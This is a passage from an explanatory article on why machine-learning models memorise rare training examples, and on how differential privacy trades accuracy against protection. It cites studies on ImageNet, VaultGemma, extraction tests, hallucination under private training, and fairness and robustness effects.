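where f is a model trained on all the data and f⁻ⁱ is a model trained without record i. If training gives the right label 95% of the time with the record and 10% of the time without it, the label's memorisation score is 0.85. Averaged over records and data sets, this score equals the generalisation gap. Differential privacy limits it for every record separately, to at most 0.095 when ε is 0.1.

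Suppose the insurer has 10,000 records, and there are 1,000 rare diseases that each affect one applicant in 10,000. About 368 of the diseases will appear exactly once in the records. Suppose everyone with a given disease belongs in the same risk class, but that class cannot be inferred from the other records. A model that memorises the labels of the 368 lone records will correctly classify future applicants with those diseases, who make up 3.7% of all applicants. A model that ignores these records has to guess among three classes and gets two thirds of these applicants wrong, which adds about 2.5 percentage points to its error.

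The data also contain lone records whose labels are useless to memorise, such as typing errors or cases so unusual that nobody similar will apply again. The learner cannot tell these records from the useful ones, because each appears only once, so it has to memorise them all to get the benefit of the useful ones. It may then expose people whose records did not improve its accuracy.

How much this matters depends on how much of the data rare cases make up. Feldman calculates the error added by not memorising them when the data follow a *Zipf distribution*, in which the second most common type of case is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. With ten classes, a learner that does not memorise these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best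 possible error of about 15%. If the data have no such long tail of rare types, the added error is negligible.

This model leaves out most of what a learner could infer about one type of case from another. A real network that has seen many kinds of leukaemia may classify a new kind correctly without memorising anything, in which case preventing memorisation would reduce its accuracy less. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much memorisation helps on real data.

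### Measuring memorisation in real networks

Retraining a network without each of its examples in turn would take far too long. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, giving each a random 70% of the images. For any one image, they could then compare the networks trained on it with the rest.

About 32% of the training images had a label memorisation score of at least 0.3. Many were mislabelled or odd, but others were correctly labelled and showed an unusual type of subject or an unusual angle. Removing the full 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6.

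Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which an individual training image helped with an individual test image. The two images often looked strikingly alike. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and most of these depended strongly on just one training image. This fits the long-tail account well, since each of those test images seems to belong to a rare type with only one training example.

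The effect on overall accuracy is smaller than in Feldman's Zipf calculation. Removing memorised images lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points more than removing random ones, though some of the memorised images were junk. Removing an image also prevents a network from learning anything else from it, besides memorising its label. The experiment shows that current networks benefit from memorised examples, but another training method might achieve the same accuracy with less memorisation.

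A memorised example can help with more than near-copies of itself. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add up the values of three pictured symbols, some of which appeared only once in training. Networks that memorised their training data could often add two of these rare symbols that they had never seen together. Networks that memorised less did significantly worse, and so did networks that processed the three pictures as a single image instead of one at a time.

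### Keeping details that do not matter

Brown and colleagues proved that for some tasks, every learner that comes close to the best possible accuracy has to retain not just the labels of many training examples but nearly everything about them, including details irrelevant to the task. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that the amount of memorisation needed varies with the task and the data.

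This is again because the learner cannot tell what will be useful. Suppose each disease has its own pattern of 20 test results out of 1,000, and the other 980 vary at random from patient to patient. A learner with ten patients who have the same disease can find the 20 results they share and discard the rest. A learner with only one doesn't know which 20 matter, so it has to keep most of the 1,000 to recognise the next patient with that disease. The proof uses artificial tasks and does not show that medical or language models need to store irrelevant details to the same extent.

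The same example shows why more data can help. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves that, for several simple classification problems, an accurate learner with only a few examples must retain an amount of information proportional to the number of details in each example. The required amount falls as the number of examples grows, at a rate that depends on the problem.

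### A small gap with a larger error

The results for and against privacy are compatible because those in favour concern the gap between training error and error on new data, while those against concern the error on new data itself. Differential privacy limits the gap, but it can raise the training error by preventing the model from fitting unusual records. For example, an ordinary model might get 1% of its training records and 6% of new records wrong, while a private one gets 8.0% and 8.1% wrong. The private model has a much smaller gap but makes more errors on new data. In the extreme case, a constant model satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 but has learned nothing from the data.

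The definition also implies a minimum number of records that any private learner needs before it can recognise a rare disease. Suppose the learner gives the right answer with probability 10% when it has no records of the disease, and the insurer wants 90%. The probability has to rise by a factor of 9. Each additional record can raise it by at most a factor of e^ε, so k records can raise it by at most e^(kε), and k has to be at least ln(9)/ε. The learner therefore needs at least 22 records if ε is 0.1 and at least two if ε is 2.

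If the insurer collected 100,000 records instead of 10,000, each of the 1,000 diseases would appear about ten times, and on average fewer than one would appear exactly once. A private learner with ε = 2 could in principle recognise most of them. If the distribution had a longer tail, however, even rarer diseases would then appear exactly once. More data therefore reduces the conflict, but how quickly depends on how much of the population belongs to very rare groups.

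### A language model with a privacy guarantee

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters and the largest openly available language model trained privately from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which is a page or two of text.

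To plan the training run, Sinha and colleagues used *scaling laws* for private training, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the number of training steps and the *noise-batch ratio*. This ratio compares the noise that DP-SGD adds with the batch size, because a larger batch dilutes the noise. They fitted the laws by training small models at various settings, with seven learning rates for each. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences per batch, and they kept the sequences short partly to save computation for such large batches. The model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction, so developers can estimate what a private model will achieve before training it.

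VaultGemma still performs well below an ordinary model of the same size. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 has a newer design and a different training recipe, so privacy does not explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. A fairer comparison would be to train the same model twice on the same data, once with clipping and noise and once without.

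They also tested whether VaultGemma would repeat its training text, by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested sometimes did.

### What the sequence guarantee leaves out

The guarantee protects one sequence, not one person or one fact. A long document spans several sequences, and somebody's address may appear on hundreds of web pages. Google's data preparation could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies, ignoring δ, the factor e^ε becomes e^14, or about 1.2 million, which offers practically no protection.

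The verbatim test had a similar limitation, because most of a million random samples probably appear only once in the training data, and models seldom repeat such text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore rechecked the zero result with 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They chose passages with only one possible continuation and excluded simple repetition. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. In one case it completed a SHA-1 hash, a string of seemingly random characters that no model could guess.

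With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2's to 13.6%. Private training therefore reduced verbatim memorisation of repeated text by only about 30%. This estimate is rough because Gemma 2 2B is a larger model and Diwan and colleagues could not see how often each passage appeared in Google's training data.

These results are consistent with the guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. But they show that "no memorisation detected" applied only to the sample tested. Diwan and colleagues also asked for contact details of people with common first names, and two of the 200 answers matched real people. They acknowledge that this does not prove memorisation, since nobody outside Google can check whether those details were in the training data.

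### More privacy, more false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that when private models cannot learn a rare fact, they tend to make something up rather than leave it out or admit ignorance. The researchers took GPT-J, whose training data ended in 2020, and trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that had not existed in 2020. They then gave the model each title, asked for an article, and used a second language model to split the result into separate claims and check them against the real article. They tested VaultGemma and several ordinary models in the same way. The scores are the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

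| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before further training | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J, further training without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J, further training with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J, further training with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| VaultGemma 1B (ε = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 |

The GPT-J rows give the clearest evidence, because only the privacy setting changes among the three trained versions. Privacy lowered scores by two to six points. With ε = 8, further training on the AI articles brought no measurable benefit. The score fell below the original, but that drop may be chance. The differences are larger in the VaultGemma comparison, but those models also differ in size or training method. On science, VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2, whose training had ended before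 any of the articles existed.

The automatic checker agreed only moderately with people about which claims had support, so five graduate students rated claims from 30 AI topics. For the topics on which both models had scored well, the students judged on average 51% of the ordinary model's claims and 43% of the private model's to be true.

Part of the explanation relates to Feldman's lone records. Ramesh and colleagues cite Kalai and Vempala's theorem that a well-calibrated language model must produce false statements at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Private training makes this worse because noise reduces the differences between the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. In a toy model that learned only which word follows which, noise gave some probability to pairs that had never occurred, and more noise produced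 more false statements. The larger private models also spread their probability over more words.

Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places to find out how often a fact must recur for the model to learn it. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all. With ε = 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. The definition of differential privacy would allow a model to learn from a single appearance when ε is 30, so the failure comes from the training method, the small data set or loose privacy accounting, and better methods might do much better. These frequencies may not apply to a model like VaultGemma, whose huge batches dilute the noise.

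Ramesh and colleagues did not try teaching the private models to decline to answer. Such training could prevent many of the false statements, if the models can tell which facts they failed to learn. According to the long-tail account, the models would still lack those facts.

### Who loses accuracy

Because private training hides rare cases, it reduces accuracy more for groups with fewer examples, as in experiments by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov that Feldman cites. Suppose a DP-SGD batch has 1,000 examples from a large group and five from a small one, and each gradient is clipped to a length of at most 1. The large group's gradients can add up to a length of 1,000, and the small group's to a length of 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 hardly affects the first sum but can drown out the second.

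People in small groups may also have the most to gain from privacy, because an attacker can more easily tell that an unusual record was in the training data when the model fits that record closely.

Li and colleagues argue that researchers too often treat small classes, unusual but valid examples and plain errors as one problem. A method that stops a model from memorising wrong labels protects privacy and does little harm, but it makes the model less fair if it also stops the model from memorising unusual but valid examples. Feldman's argument suggests that no method can reliably tell the two apart when each example appears only once. Somebody has to check the records or ask the small groups for even more of their data.

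### Robust and private at once

A system may need to resist adversarial examples as well as protect its training data. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) found that training for robustness can make it easier to infer whether a particular example was in the training data (membership inference). Attackers' advantage over guessing was up to 4.5 times as large against some robust models as against ordinary ones.

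Adversarial training trains the model to give the right label everywhere within r of each training example, so each example influences a larger region. Robust models also have much higher robust accuracy on training images than on new ones, and an attacker can use this gap to recognise training images. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* also treats robustness and privacy as conflicting goals.

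The conflict may not be permanent. If a lack of data causes much of the robust gap, more data should reduce both the gap and the leak. Li and colleagues also report that memorising the labels of unusual examples can make a model less robust. If so, limiting memorisation could improve both privacy and robustness. A developer can apply DP-SGD to adversarial training by clipping the gradient from each altered example. The privacy guarantee would still hold, but both the attacks and the noise would reduce accuracy.

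Privacy can also interact badly with a different kind of robustness, resistance to malicious participants in training. Suppose several hospitals train a model together. Each sends the server a noisy gradient instead of its records, and some may send false ones. The server protects itself, for example by averaging only the gradients that agree best with one another. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, proved that in this setting a little more privacy can widen the worst-case generalisation gap.

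Noise spreads out the honest gradients, so a false one can differ more from them without standing out. When privacy is weak, the malicious hospitals can also detect whether a particular record is in the data and change their attack accordingly. The final model then depends heavily on that one record, as it must for the gap to be large. Once the noise is strong enough to hide the record, this attack fails, and further noise shrinks the gap as usual. The general limit of e^ε − 1 + δ holds throughout, but at weak privacy it is too loose to rule out the increase. The alignment Papernot hoped for may therefore depend on how strong the privacy is and who takes part in the training.

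### Following the rare cases as data grow

Researchers could find out how lasting the conflict is by training pairs of models that have the same design, data and computing budget and differ only in privacy. The privacy guarantee would cover all of a person's data, not just one sequence. They would repeat this with ten and a hundred times as much data, and record the error separately for types of case that appear once, ten times and a hundred times.

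With invented facts or artificial patients, the researchers would know the frequencies exactly. They could then compare the number of records each private model needs with the minimum that the definition requires. If private models needed hundreds of records where the definition allows two, most of the present loss of accuracy would come from the methods, and better methods could remove it. If private models came close to the minimum and ordinary models were still more accurate, the remaining difference would come from the guarantee itself.

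Researchers should then track the overall difference in error as the data grow. If it fell towards zero, developers could make up for the accuracy lost to privacy by using more data. If it levelled off because new rare types kept appearing, they would have to choose between accuracy for those types and privacy for the people in them, or have the model refer such cases to a person. Researchers would still need real data to measure how long the tail of rare types is in medicine, language or lending, because the designers of an artificial population choose its tail.
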